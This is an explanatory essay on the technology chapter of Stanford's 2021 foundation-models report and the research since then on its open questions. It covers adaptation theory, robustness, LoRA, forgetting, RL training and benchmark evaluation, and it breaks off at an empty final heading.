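# The technology chapter of Stanford's 2021 foundation models report and what became of its research questions

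## The report and the questions in its technology chapter

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad body of data that people can adapt to many different tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term. The report, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, is about 200 pages long and has four parts, on capabilities, applications, technology and society. The technology chapter covers building, adapting, testing and securing these models, as well as attempts to understand them, and lists problems for researchers to take up.

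The project began with surprise at OpenAI's GPT-3. The model had learned only to predict the next piece of text, yet it could answer questions, translate and summarize documents. Percy Liang, the computer scientist who founded the center, first planned to build a copy, but soon widened the plan to testing and documenting such models in the open. He recounts this in *Percy Liang on the Center for Research on Foundation Models* (2022), published by the center's parent, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

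An informal group of students, faculty and researchers formed at Stanford in March 2021, and over 100 people eventually wrote the report. Liang and Rishi Bommasani led the work, while small teams wrote the 26 sections. In the technology chapter, the teams ranged from one person, for the section on training, to seven. The authors note that not all of them hold every view in the text. The first version came out in August 2021 and a revised one in July 2022. The revision cites papers from 2022, so not every statement in it can be assumed to reflect the authors' views in August 2021.

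### How a foundation model comes to summarize an article

GPT-3 is a neural network, a very large formula with 175 billion adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text as a sequence of words and word fragments and gives a probability for each word or fragment that might come next.

The layout of the formula follows the transformer, a network design from 2017. Its central operation, self-attention, compares positions in the text directly with one another. If an article mentions a minister in its first line and "she" forty words later, the model can link the two in one step. Computer chips can make these comparisons in parallel, which is much of the reason training on a huge scale became practical. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so an article twice as long needs about four times as many.

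In self-supervised learning, the exercises come from the training text itself, so nobody labels it. The training program hides the next word, the model assigns probabilities to the candidates, and the hidden word serves as the answer. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word. If that probability is one half, the penalty is about 0.69, and if it is one in a hundred, the penalty is about 4.6. The average penalty is the pretraining loss, and the training program keeps adjusting the model's parameters to reduce it. This long first phase is called pretraining, though Bommasani and colleagues often just say "training". Google's 2018 model BERT learned from a variant in which the missing word can be in the middle of a sentence.

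At this point GPT-3 can continue a newspaper article, but it has not been adapted to summarize one. The first of two main ways to adapt it is fine-tuning. For example, a newspaper could collect a few thousand of its articles with summaries by its editors, and continue training the model on those pairs. Fine-tuning changes some or all of the parameters, so it requires either access to them or a provider willing to do the work.

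The other way, in-context learning, changes no parameters. The user puts the article into the input and adds an instruction, or a few examples of articles with their summaries. Bommasani and colleagues mention the instruction "TL;DR", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read". On web pages, a brief summary tends to follow those letters, so a model that is good at predicting what comes next will tend to write one.

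### Emergence and homogenization

The report is organized around two ideas, emergence and homogenization. Emergence means that a system's behavior arises from training rather than being explicitly built in. Homogenization means that many applications come to rely on the same methods, or even the same model.

Bommasani and colleagues trace emergence and homogenization through three decades. When machine learning spread in the 1990s, programmers stopped writing out the rules for a task and let an algorithm infer them from examples, and one generic algorithm could serve many tasks. Around 2010, with deep learning, human experts no longer had to decide which features of an image or a sentence matter, and one network design could serve many applications. With foundation models, whole abilities emerge, and applications share the same trained model. The report's usual example is in-context learning,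 which was barely visible in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but became a practical way of using GPT-3, although OpenAI had not specifically trained for it.

The definition of emergence drew an objection from the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. A behavior that no one designed is a mark of any self-organizing system, Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, pointed out. Steinhardt preferred to keep the word for a change in kind that follows from a change in quantity, as when ice melts. GPT-3's arithmetic was one example: the ability appeared over a 30-fold increase in model size. The distinction matters for forecasting. If abilities can appear at a threshold, tests on a small model may give little warning about a large one. (The report slides between the two senses, and its section on safety uses something close to Steinhardt's.)

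The worry comes from combining the two ideas. Suppose a hospital, a law firm and a newspaper all build summarizers on one model, and that model tends to overlook the word "not". All three products may then have the same fault. None of the three organizations introduced it, and because the behavior emerged, no design document describes it. On the other hand, a repair to the base model could help all three at once. Steinhardt also estimated that new abilities had taken between six months and five years to go from first signs to being everywhere, while institutions often need years or decades to respond.

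The introduction states that "any flaws in the model are blindly inherited by all adapted models". The interpretability section is more cautious. According to that section, no one knows how far the adapted versions of a model share the same inner workings, and if they share little, inheritance could be uneven. The introduction's claim makes the technical questions urgent, but it is partly an open question itself and is better read as a strong hypothesis, with some supporting cases, than as a finding.

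### Ten open questions

The table lists the main open question in each of ten sections of the chapter. In the table, a "distribution shift" is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, and a "mechanism" is a set of internal computations that produces a given behavior.

| Section | Main open question |
|---|---|
| Modeling | Which network designs can handle very long inputs, several kinds of data and a memory that developers can update? |
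| Training | Do far more efficient training methods exist, and could one method work for every kind of data? |
| Adaptation | How can a model keep learning from a changing stream of data without forgetting what it knew? |
| Evaluation | How can testers measure a foundation model itself, apart from the tasks people adapt it to? |
| Systems | How can algorithms, software and hardware develop together when models grow much faster than chips improve? |
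| Data | How should developers select, document and trace training data at this scale? |
| Security and privacy | Can a foundation model protect the applications built on it instead of being their shared weak point? |
| Robustness | Which kinds of distribution shift does pretraining help with, and which does it leave unsolved? |
| Theory | Under what conditions does a low pretraining loss guarantee that a model will adapt well, and why? |
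| Interpretability | Do the many adapted versions of a model rely on shared mechanisms or on separate ones? |

An eleventh section covers AI safety and alignment, meaning the large-scale dangers of advanced systems and the difficulty of giving them the goals people intend.

Progress would mean different things for different questions. The theory question is precise enough for a proof, at least in simple settings. The robustness question calls for measurements under each type of shift. The data section mostly proposes building a "data hub", a shared set of tools for storing datasets, checking their quality and tracking their licenses. Building one would not necessarily show which data make a good model.

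The chapter is a survey with expert judgment added. It reports no new experiments, and its figures come from papers that had appeared elsewhere. It can therefore show what a large group of specialists thought important, and why, but not whether they were right. Their judgment was also not independent of their own research. Sang Michael Xie and Ananya Kumar, for instance, co-wrote the robustness section, which cites papers by both of them, and four of that section's seven authors also worked on the theory section. This overlap is normal in a survey, since the people who know a problem well are usually the ones working on it, but it makes a problem's place in the chapter weak evidence of its importance to the wider field. The report did receive some outside checking, as Bommasani and colleagues thank more than thirty people, including Steinhardt, for comments.

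### The criticism of 2021 and the reply

The center held its first workshop within weeks of its launch, and some AI experts there objected to the framing, according to Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021). Stanford CRFM then published commentaries by several of the critics on its own site, in *Commentaries Responding to "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models"* (2021). The dispute was partly about the name and partly about the technical question of whether models of this kind could ever become reliable enough to build on.

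Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis (2021) argued in *Has AI found a new Foundation?* that an operating system is a foundation because it does its job with almost perfect reliability, and that programmers can build on it only for that reason. They argued that language models offered no similar reliability. They gave GPT-3 a story in which a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks the mixture and dies. They also cited the linguist Allyson Ettinger, who had found that BERT completes both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with "bird".

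The second example is better evidence because it changes one word and holds everything else fixed, which isolates what the model fails to use. The juice story is a single continuation of a single prompt. It proves that such failures happen, but it is little evidence of how often they happen or whether a larger model would make the same mistake. Marcus and Davis drew a much wider conclusion. They argued that a general intelligence needs several things that pretraining is an attempt to do without, including a running record of the state of the world, knowledge that it can reuse in inferences, and a grasp of how the meaning of a whole depends on its parts.

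Some of their charges against the report go too far, at least against the revised text. They complained that it ignores what linguists and psychologists know, but the evaluation section proposes borrowing tests from psycholinguistics. They saw no ideas from software engineering, but the systems section discusses counterparts to unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers run on their code. They also wrote that foundation models have "no natural way to interface with databases". The chapter gives a good deal of space to retrieval-based models, which look up passages in an external store before they answer. (Looking up a passage is still some way short of what Marcus and Davis had in mind, which was fetching an exchange rate and multiplying by it.)

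Marcus and Davis also complained that the report keeps assuming its problems will be solved and never explains how, and this complaint is harder to dismiss. The modeling section, for example, lists compositionality, the dependence of wholes on their parts that Marcus and Davis asked for, as one of five properties that future models should have. It then calls a better balance between compositionality and sensitivity to context a promising avenue for research, which supports doing the research but gives little reason to expect it to succeed.

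Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, had a different objection. In *Response on "Foundation Models"*, Malik (2021) accepted pretraining followed by fine-tuning, which his own group had used in 2014 to detect objects in images. He rejected the idea that language models could be a template for all of AI research, though he allowed that the authors might not have intended so strong a claim. He argued that large language models lack grounding, the connection of words to perception and action, and called them useful "castles in the air" without it. Malik holds the embodiment hypothesis, that intelligence develops through an agent's sensing and acting in an environment.

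Bommasani and Liang replied in October 2021 in Stanford HAI's *Reflections on Foundation Models*. They agreed that grounding matters but denied that foundation models have to lack it, since the category is wider than language models. CLIP learns from images paired with text, and MERLOT from YouTube videos with transcribed speech. PIGLeT joins a language model to a neural model of how physical objects behave. These examples show that foundation models can learn from more than text. They answer Malik's main point less well, because CLIP and MERLOT learn from recordings of the world, while the embodiment hypothesis is about learners that act in it and experience the consequences.

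Bommasani and Liang said they had deliberately chosen "foundation" over "foundational", and that they did not believe such models alone were the foundation of AI. They wrote that a foundation can be shaky, and that the existing ones were. They also thought the models could work alongside the more structured methods that critics feared losing, such as causal networks and formal systems. A foundation model would supply quick guesses, and a slower method would do the deliberate reasoning. Here they conceded something to Marcus and Davis, by allowing that a pretrained model may need other machinery around it. In their reply, they did not mention the juice story or the robin, and they offered no test for whether more training would fix a given failure.

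## Theory and controlled experiments on adaptation and robustness

Whether more pretraining would make a better foundation is partly a mathematical question. In the theory section of the technology chapter, Bommasani and colleagues separate what pretraining contributes to an adapted model from what the adaptation data contribute. They do it with an inequality:

$$L_{\text{adapt}} \le L^{\star}_{\text{adapt}} + \text{generalization error}$$

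The left side is the adapted model's expected loss on new cases of its task. The minimal adaptation loss, $L^{\star}_{\text{adapt}}$, is the lowest expected loss that the chosen adaptation method could reach from this pretrained model with unlimited data. The generalization error comes from having only a sample, and is the sum of two differences: the chosen parameters' loss on new cases minus their loss on the sample, and the best parameters' loss on the sample minus their loss on new cases.

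Suppose a newspaper adapts a model to sort readers' letters by topic, using 500 labeled letters. (All the numbers are invented.) The best possible adaptation would have a loss of 0.20 on new letters and 0.18 on the 500. Training finds other parameters, with a loss of 0.27 on new letters and 0.15 on the 500. The generalization error is then (0.27 − 0.15) + (0.18 − 0.20) = 0.10. The bound is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, which is above the actual loss of 0.27. More labeled letters would reduce the generalization error but not the 0.20, which depends on the pretrained model and the adaptation method.

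Ordinary learning theory already deals with generalization error, though its account of large neural networks is incomplete. Foundation models raise a new question about the other term, minimal adaptation loss. When and why does a low pretraining loss imply that this loss is also low? The two losses concern different data and usually different tasks, so there is no obvious reason why one should control the other.

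### Why pretraining loss is not enough

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, looked for models with the same pretraining loss that differ in how well they adapt. They generated artificial text from known rules, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss, and trained BERT-style models until they came close to it. They then froze each model and trained a linear classifier on its internal representations (linear probing) for tasks such as identifying a hidden grammatical category.

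An ordinary transformer with 235 million parameters had a pretraining loss of 3.204 and an accuracy of 49.2%. Another had almost the same loss, 3.206, but an accuracy of only 42.3%, because the researchers had added a training objective meant to make it worse at other tasks. They also calculated the results for a lookup table that gives the exact probability of every missing word, which had the lowest possible loss, 3.196, but an accuracy of only 39.7%.

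Liu and colleagues attributed the difference to flatness. A model is flat if small changes to its parameters barely raise its loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. On another grammar task, the spoiled model was more than twice as sharp as the ordinary one and 5.5 points less accurate. They also proved that stochastic gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, moves toward flatter models once the loss has reached its minimum. (They trained their models with AdamW, so the proof does not strictly cover them.) Artificial text is very different from web text, but one counterexample is enough to show that no theorem can guarantee good adaptation from pretraining loss alone. Such a theorem must also assume something about the training algorithm or the parameters it finds.

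*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that longer pretraining can make a language model perform worse after fine-tuning. The researchers took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining, and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). After fine-tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token copy did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token copy on a test of instruction following, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. It did no better than a copy with half the pretraining. The researchers did not see this decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

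To find out why, they pretrained much smaller models, of 15 to 90 million parameters, and added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had been in pretraining. Their mathematical version is a simple linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Let $d$ be the network's width, $\gamma^2$ the variance of the noise and $\sigma_n$ the strength of the newest feature. Learning that feature changes the loss after noise by at least

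$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

This is positive once $\sigma_n$ falls below $2d\gamma^2$. Past that point, each new feature adds more fragility than it is worth.

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) provides some independent support. Its experiments fine-tuned copies of OLMo on math problems and also showed that longer pretraining can make fine-tuning less stable. But Springer and colleagues' result does not quite show that the minimal adaptation loss went up, because that quantity assumes a perfect search for the best adaptation, and a good one might exist that ordinary fine-tuning misses.

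The size of the steps, which is set by the learning rate, does seem to matter. Developers usually shrink the learning rate toward the end of pretraining. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found that models get sharper as this happens. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant, then rose steeply when the rate fell. The damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues call this evidence correlational. Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, varied the schedule themselves and found that leaving out the decrease helps fine-tuning.

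Springer and colleagues could fairly doubt that the learning-rate schedule is the whole explanation. The learning rate fell to zero in all of their small-model runs, and longer pretraining still made the models more fragile.

### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning does not fit the inequality at all. It changes no parameters, so there is no adaptation loss to minimize.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed a different theory, in which the prompt is evidence about what kind of document the model has in front of it. Their example is a prompt with "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". Short biographies tend to go from name to nationality to occupation. To predict biographies well, a model has to recognize one from its first sentences, and if it does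 the same with the prompt, it will answer "Polish". In symbols, with "concept" standing for the hidden type of document:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{concept}} p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the examples make "name, then nationality" 90% likely and "name, then occupation" 10% likely. If "Polish" has a probability of 80% under the nationality pattern and zero under the occupation pattern, the model gives it a probability of 72% (90% of 80%). More examples raise the 90%.

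The difficulty is that prompts differ from ordinary text, where "German" is rarely followed by "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that with enough examples the model's prediction still becomes the best possible, provided that each example adds more evidence about the concept than the unlikely transitions between examples take away. The proof assumes that the model has learned its pretraining distribution perfectly and that this distribution included the concept.

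They tested the idea on artificial documents built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with more and longer examples. It did not rise when the pretraining data had only one concept or when the prompt used a concept absent from that data. Bigger models were sometimes more accurate at the same pretraining loss. In one setting, a 12-layer and a 16-layer transformer both had a loss of 1.33, but the first reached 81% accuracy and the second 85%. The error ranges overlap, though, and the advantage disappeared in the easiest setting.

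Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) raised the main objection in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*. Suppose a model estimates the probability of heads from fifty coin flips, then makes up several more flips and estimates it again. The invented flips contain no new information, so a Bayesian's estimate must stay the same on average. Falck and colleagues found that the estimates of Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 drifted in some settings, and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

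Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accepted this in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* and measured the deviation as the number of extra bits a model needs to encode the next observation, compared with an ideal Bayesian predictor. After 256 observations of a two-way outcome, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 needed 0.020 extra bits and the 14-billion one needed 0.011. These are small amounts, since a fair coin flip takes one bit. (The measurement mixes in 1% of uniform guessing to avoid probabilities near zero.) On a harder task, continuing number sequences with two input variables, the smaller model still needed 0.318 extra bits after 100 examples. The exact Bayesian claim is therefore false, but it is a good approximation on simple statistical tasks.

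Later experiments also help explain why Xie and colleagues' model failed on unfamiliar concepts. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on varying numbers of tasks. With few tasks, the models behaved like a Bayesian who believes that only the training tasks exist, while with many, they behaved like one who knows the wider family the tasks came from, and could handle new members of it. At intermediate numbers, long training pushed them back toward the memorized tasks. Xie and colleagues' model was trained on only five concepts, so one would expect it to memorize them.

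In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a 300-million-parameter transformer on sequences from random artificial languages, using a new language for each sequence and no human language. They then fed it Wikipedia text in six languages without changing its parameters. Its prediction loss fell from eight bits per byte, equivalent to random guessing, to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes. This shows that a transformer can learn the general skill of inferring a pattern from context. It doesn't establish whether GPT-3 acquired the same skill from ordinary text, since GPT-3's training did not demand it so directly.

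### Robustness and the CLIP result

CLIP, the model trained on images with accompanying text, is the best evidence in the chapter's robustness section that pretraining helps when the test data differ in kind from the adaptation data. CLIP and ResNet50, a standard image classifier, both reach 76% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos. CLIP is 6 points better on ImageNetV2, a newer set of similar photos, and 35 points better on ImageNet Sketch, which consists of drawings.

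Bommasani and colleagues define "effective robustness" as the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance. That definition is too loose, because a model that scores 30% on both would count as perfectly robust. Rohan Taori and colleagues, who introduced the measure in 2020, plotted how out-of-distribution accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy across many standard models. Effective robustness is the number of percentage points by which a model's out-of-distribution accuracy exceeds that trend. The chapter compares two models with equal ImageNet accuracy, which gives a rough version of this measure.

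In 2022, Alex Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of CLIP's gain in robustness, including the size of the training set, the use of language and the training objective. The variety of the training images explained most of the gain, and the other factors explained little or none of it. When they trained a CLIP-style model on ImageNet photos with the photos' original captions, it was no more robust than ordinary classifiers.

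Varied training data, however, could help either by teaching a model to cope with unfamiliar styles or by leaving few styles unfamiliar. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, by Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues, separated these effects by filtering a web-scale dataset into natural photos and renditions such as drawings. CLIP models trained on only one kind did much worse on the other. A good part of CLIP's 35-point advantage on sketches may therefore come from having seen many sketches in training. The advantage is still useful for classifying sketches, but it is weaker evidence that pretraining will help with something new.

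The chapter names two kinds of shift that pretraining will probably not solve. The first is spurious correlation. If cows in the training photos usually stand on grass, a model may use the grass to recognize the cow, and more photos with the same bias will not correct this. The second is change over time. For example, a model cannot learn who won an election from text written before it.

### How fine-tuning can damage good features

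The choice of adaptation method affects robustness too. In 2022, Ananya Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with linear probing on ten datasets. On average, fine-tuning was 2 points more accurate in-distribution but 7 points less accurate out-of-distribution.

Kumar and colleagues' explanation starts with the last layer, or head, which turns the model's features into an answer. For a new task, the head usually begins with random values, so its first answers are bad. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole network at once, so features that were already good change to suit a head that is still wrong. They also change only for the kinds of input in the adaptation data. If those are all photos, features that respond only to drawings stay the same. The head ends up matched to the altered photo features and makes errors on drawings. The researchers proved that this happens in a two-layer linear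 network when the pretrained features are good and the new inputs differ greatly from the adaptation data.

The remedy is to train the head alone first and then fine-tune the whole model. The errors are already small when full fine-tuning begins, so the features change less. Across the same datasets, this method was 1 point better than ordinary fine-tuning in-distribution and 10 points better out-of-distribution.

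### Choosing an adaptation method

In practice, robustness is rarely the only consideration. The chapter lists three others: how much memory and storage the user has, how much labeled data there is for the task, and how much access the provider allows. Someone who can only send text to a model and read its output has to rely on prompting. Someone who has access to the parameters but limited hardware usually trains a small number of them.

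The best-known way to do this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It freezes each large table of parameters and trains two thin tables whose product is added to it. A typical table in GPT-3 has 12,288 rows and columns, or about 151 million numbers. Two thin tables of 12,288 by 4 and 4 by 12,288 contain only 98,304 numbers. Their product is the same size as the original table but can change it in only four independent directions. Doing this for two tables in each of GPT-3's 96 layers means training about 19 million numbers instead of 175 billion.

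The chapter left open how well such methods would perform as models grew. In 2024, Dan Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, but also forgot less of what the model already knew. In 2025, John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines reported that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets if applied to every layer, but did worse when the data exceeded its capacity. As of 2026, LoRA is a reasonable default for modest amounts of data, and Rofin and colleagues list it among the methods for reducing forgetting.

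### Continual adaptation and forgetting

The chapter calls continual adaptation a "grand challenge". The aim is a model that learns from a changing stream of data and ends up as good as if it had trained on all of it mixed together. The main obstacle is forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old abilities as they gain new ones. Rofin and colleagues define forgetting as a large rise, after fine-tuning, in the loss on data unrelated to the new task.

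Experiments by Rofin and colleagues suggest that limited capacity does not fully explain why models lose general ability during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at different learning rates and compared them at the same training loss on the new task. The models trained at lower learning rates kept more of their general ability, and their internal representations had rotated less from those of the base model. So a model can fit the same new data in several ways, some of which destroy less of what the base model could do. They recommend the smallest learning rate that still works for the new task, though they did not measure how well their models handled new examples of it.

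In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When both methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting. The distance between the trained model's answers on the new task and the base model's answers predicted how much was forgotten. Reinforcement learning works with answers the model already gives, which tends to keep that distance small, while fine-tuning on answers from another source can make it much larger.

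In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) studied the OLMo-1B copies that Springer and colleagues had found hard to fine-tune. Either replaying some pretraining data throughout fine-tuning or moving gradually from the pretraining loss to the new one also reduced the damage, while performance on the new task stayed strong. Replay requires access to the pretraining data, which most users of a released model lack.

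These experiments mostly involve a single change, from pretraining to one new task, in models of a few billion parameters or fewer. A model updated with the news every week for years would go through hundreds of such changes, and small losses could add up. The chapter already cited evidence that repeated small edits to a model cause substantial forgetting, even with methods designed to keep everything else unchanged.

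## What released models show about training, evaluation and data

Large released models provide much of the evidence on how the chapter's ideas work at full scale, since few groups other than the companies that release them can afford training runs of that size. But these companies change the data, the network and the adaptation method together, and often publish little about any of them, so the effect of each change is hard to isolate. Researchers who study forgetting can isolate an effect by training a small model twice and changing one thing between the runs.

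### The five properties

Bommasani and colleagues wanted future models to have five properties: expressivity, scalability, multimodality, memory capacity and compositionality. Expressivity is the ability to represent complicated patterns, including links between distant parts of an input. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens, and by 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 could take in a million. The researchers had looked to designs that avoid comparing every position in the input with every other. Some models now use such designs in part of the network, but engineers also made ordinary self-attention more efficient. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, computes the same result while moving less data between a chip's fast and slow memory.

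A model that accepts a long input may still make poor use of it. In 2024, Cheng-Ping Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models whose developers claimed a capacity of at least 32,000 tokens. Only about half still performed satisfactorily at that length.

Scalability is the ability to make good use of more data and hardware. Mixture-of-experts, one method the chapter mentioned, is now common. It divides parts of the network into many small subnetworks and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

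Models can now also process several kinds of data in a single network. CLIP used separate networks for images and text and compared their outputs, whereas OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o is one network trained on text, images and audio.

The chapter discussed retrieval-based models, in which a developer could correct a fact by replacing a stored passage. Today's products also look things up, but usually by giving an ordinary model a search tool. Most of the model's knowledge stays in its parameters, so an outdated fact there can contradict a passage the model retrieves.

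Compositionality is the hardest to judge, since no network design made for it has been widely adopted. Nouha Dziri and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right. Models have since become much better at such problems, largely by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Writing out steps is a kind of composition, but it happens in the text a model produces and gives little evidence of whether the model's internal representations are built from reusable parts.

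### Models that grew faster than chips

According to the systems section, the leading language models were growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity of a single chip grew about tenfold in four years, or 1.8-fold a year. Developers had to make up the remaining 5.6-fold each year, a thousandfold over four years, by using more chips, running them for longer or wasting less of their capacity.

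That pace did not last. In 2024, Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation used to train frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Epoch AI also estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, so the largest training runs were probably using a growing share of the world's supply of computing power.

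The number of parameters grew far more slowly. DeepSeek-V3 is less than four times the size of GPT-3, which came out four and a half years earlier. One reason is a 2022 result from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat a 280-billion-parameter model trained with the same amount of computation, because Chinchilla had trained on more text. The chapter was right that chips alone would not keep up, but it based its growth rate on about three unusual years.

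### Goals in the training objective

GPT-3's ability to follow a prompt was almost incidental to its training. Alex Tamkin, who wrote the training section, asked whether the training objective could include carrying out goals in a complex world. A model trained this way would learn from raw interaction, without people labeling data or constructing tasks.

The closest thing in wide use is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeek described its version in January 2025 in the paper on its model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers started from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3 and gave it problems in mathematics and programming. A simple program checked each final answer against the known solution, or ran the code on test cases. For each problem the model wrote a group of $G$ answers, and answer $i$ received a reward $r_i$. The training method then calculated how far each answer was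 above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the words of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem.

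An experimental version, R1-Zero, trained in this way without first imitating any worked solutions. Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers also became longer, and it began to recheck its own steps, though no one had shown it how. (It also mixed languages and was hard to read, so the released R1 went through additional rounds of training on selected examples.)

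Yang Yue and colleagues questioned in 2025 how much of this was new ability. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original pretrained models caught up or overtook them when given hundreds. This suggests the training mostly made a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce. Later that year, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported that much longer training let a model solve some problems that the base model never solved, so the limit may depend on how long the training lasts.

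R1 matches Tamkin's description in one important respect, in that its training rewards success at a task. It differs considerably in others, because a mathematics problem is not a complex world and the reinforcement learning follows ordinary pretraining instead of replacing it. Developers also construct tasks on a very large scale, which Tamkin had hoped to avoid. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, and there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

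Tamkin's other hope was for one self-supervised objective that would work on every kind of data. Meta's data2vec came close in 2022 by using the same objective for speech, images and text. The model sees an input with parts hidden and predicts the internal representation of the complete input. But Meta still trained a separate model for each kind of data. A more common approach has been to convert everything into tokens and predict the next one. Meta's Chameleon, from 2024, turns a picture into 1,024 tokens, though a separately trained network does the conversion. The field now has fewer objectives than in 2021, but it has not settled on one. Many image generators, for example, learn to remove noise from pictures instead of predicting tokens.

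### Evaluation after HELM

The evaluation section distinguishes intrinsic evaluation, which tests the foundation model itself, from extrinsic evaluation, which tests a model adapted from it for a particular task. A good extrinsic result may be due to the foundation model or to skillful adaptation. Bommasani and colleagues therefore asked evaluators to report the resources used for adaptation, including any data used to choose a prompt and the level of access to the foundation model required. They also wanted evaluations to measure qualities besides accuracy, such as fairness and efficiency.

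When the center opened in 2021, Stanford HAI named open tools for training and evaluating models as a major focus. The main result for evaluation was *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), which Percy Liang and colleagues published in 2022. It covered 30 models and 42 scenarios, such as answering questions about Wikipedia articles. For 16 core scenarios, the team aimed to measure accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They covered 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and measure, or 87.5%. Before HELM, models had been tested on an average of 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common. HELM raised the average to 96%.

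HELM also showed why evaluations should report how a model is adapted to a task. Meta's OPT model scored 79.1% on a test of everyday reasoning when it rated each possible ending separately. When one prompt listed all the endings and the model had to answer with a letter, it scored 30.2%, barely better than guessing. HELM dealt with this by prompting every model the same way, which makes comparisons fairer but doesn't show how well each model could do with its best prompt.

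How well a model performs now also depends on how much computation it uses to answer. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a set of visual puzzles and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, a difference that a single accuracy figure would not show.

Stanford's current general leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, dates from 2025 and uses five harder benchmarks, while a separate leaderboard covers safety. Much model comparison now relies on composite scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. This is close to a proposal in the chapter to infer a foundation model's quality from many extrinsic results.

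Composite scores became more useful as individual benchmarks became too easy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86% less than three years later. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimate that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so there is less room for improvement than the scores suggest. On SWE-bench, which tests models on real software repairs, the best score rose from 4.4% to 71.7% in one year, according to Stanford's 2025 AI Index.

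A benchmark can also fail to measure what its name suggests. Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in 2025 and found that many lacked a clear definition of the ability they were testing. Only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. Bommasani and colleagues had already suggested checking whether intrinsic measures predict the performance of adapted models.

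### Pretraining loss as a measure of progress

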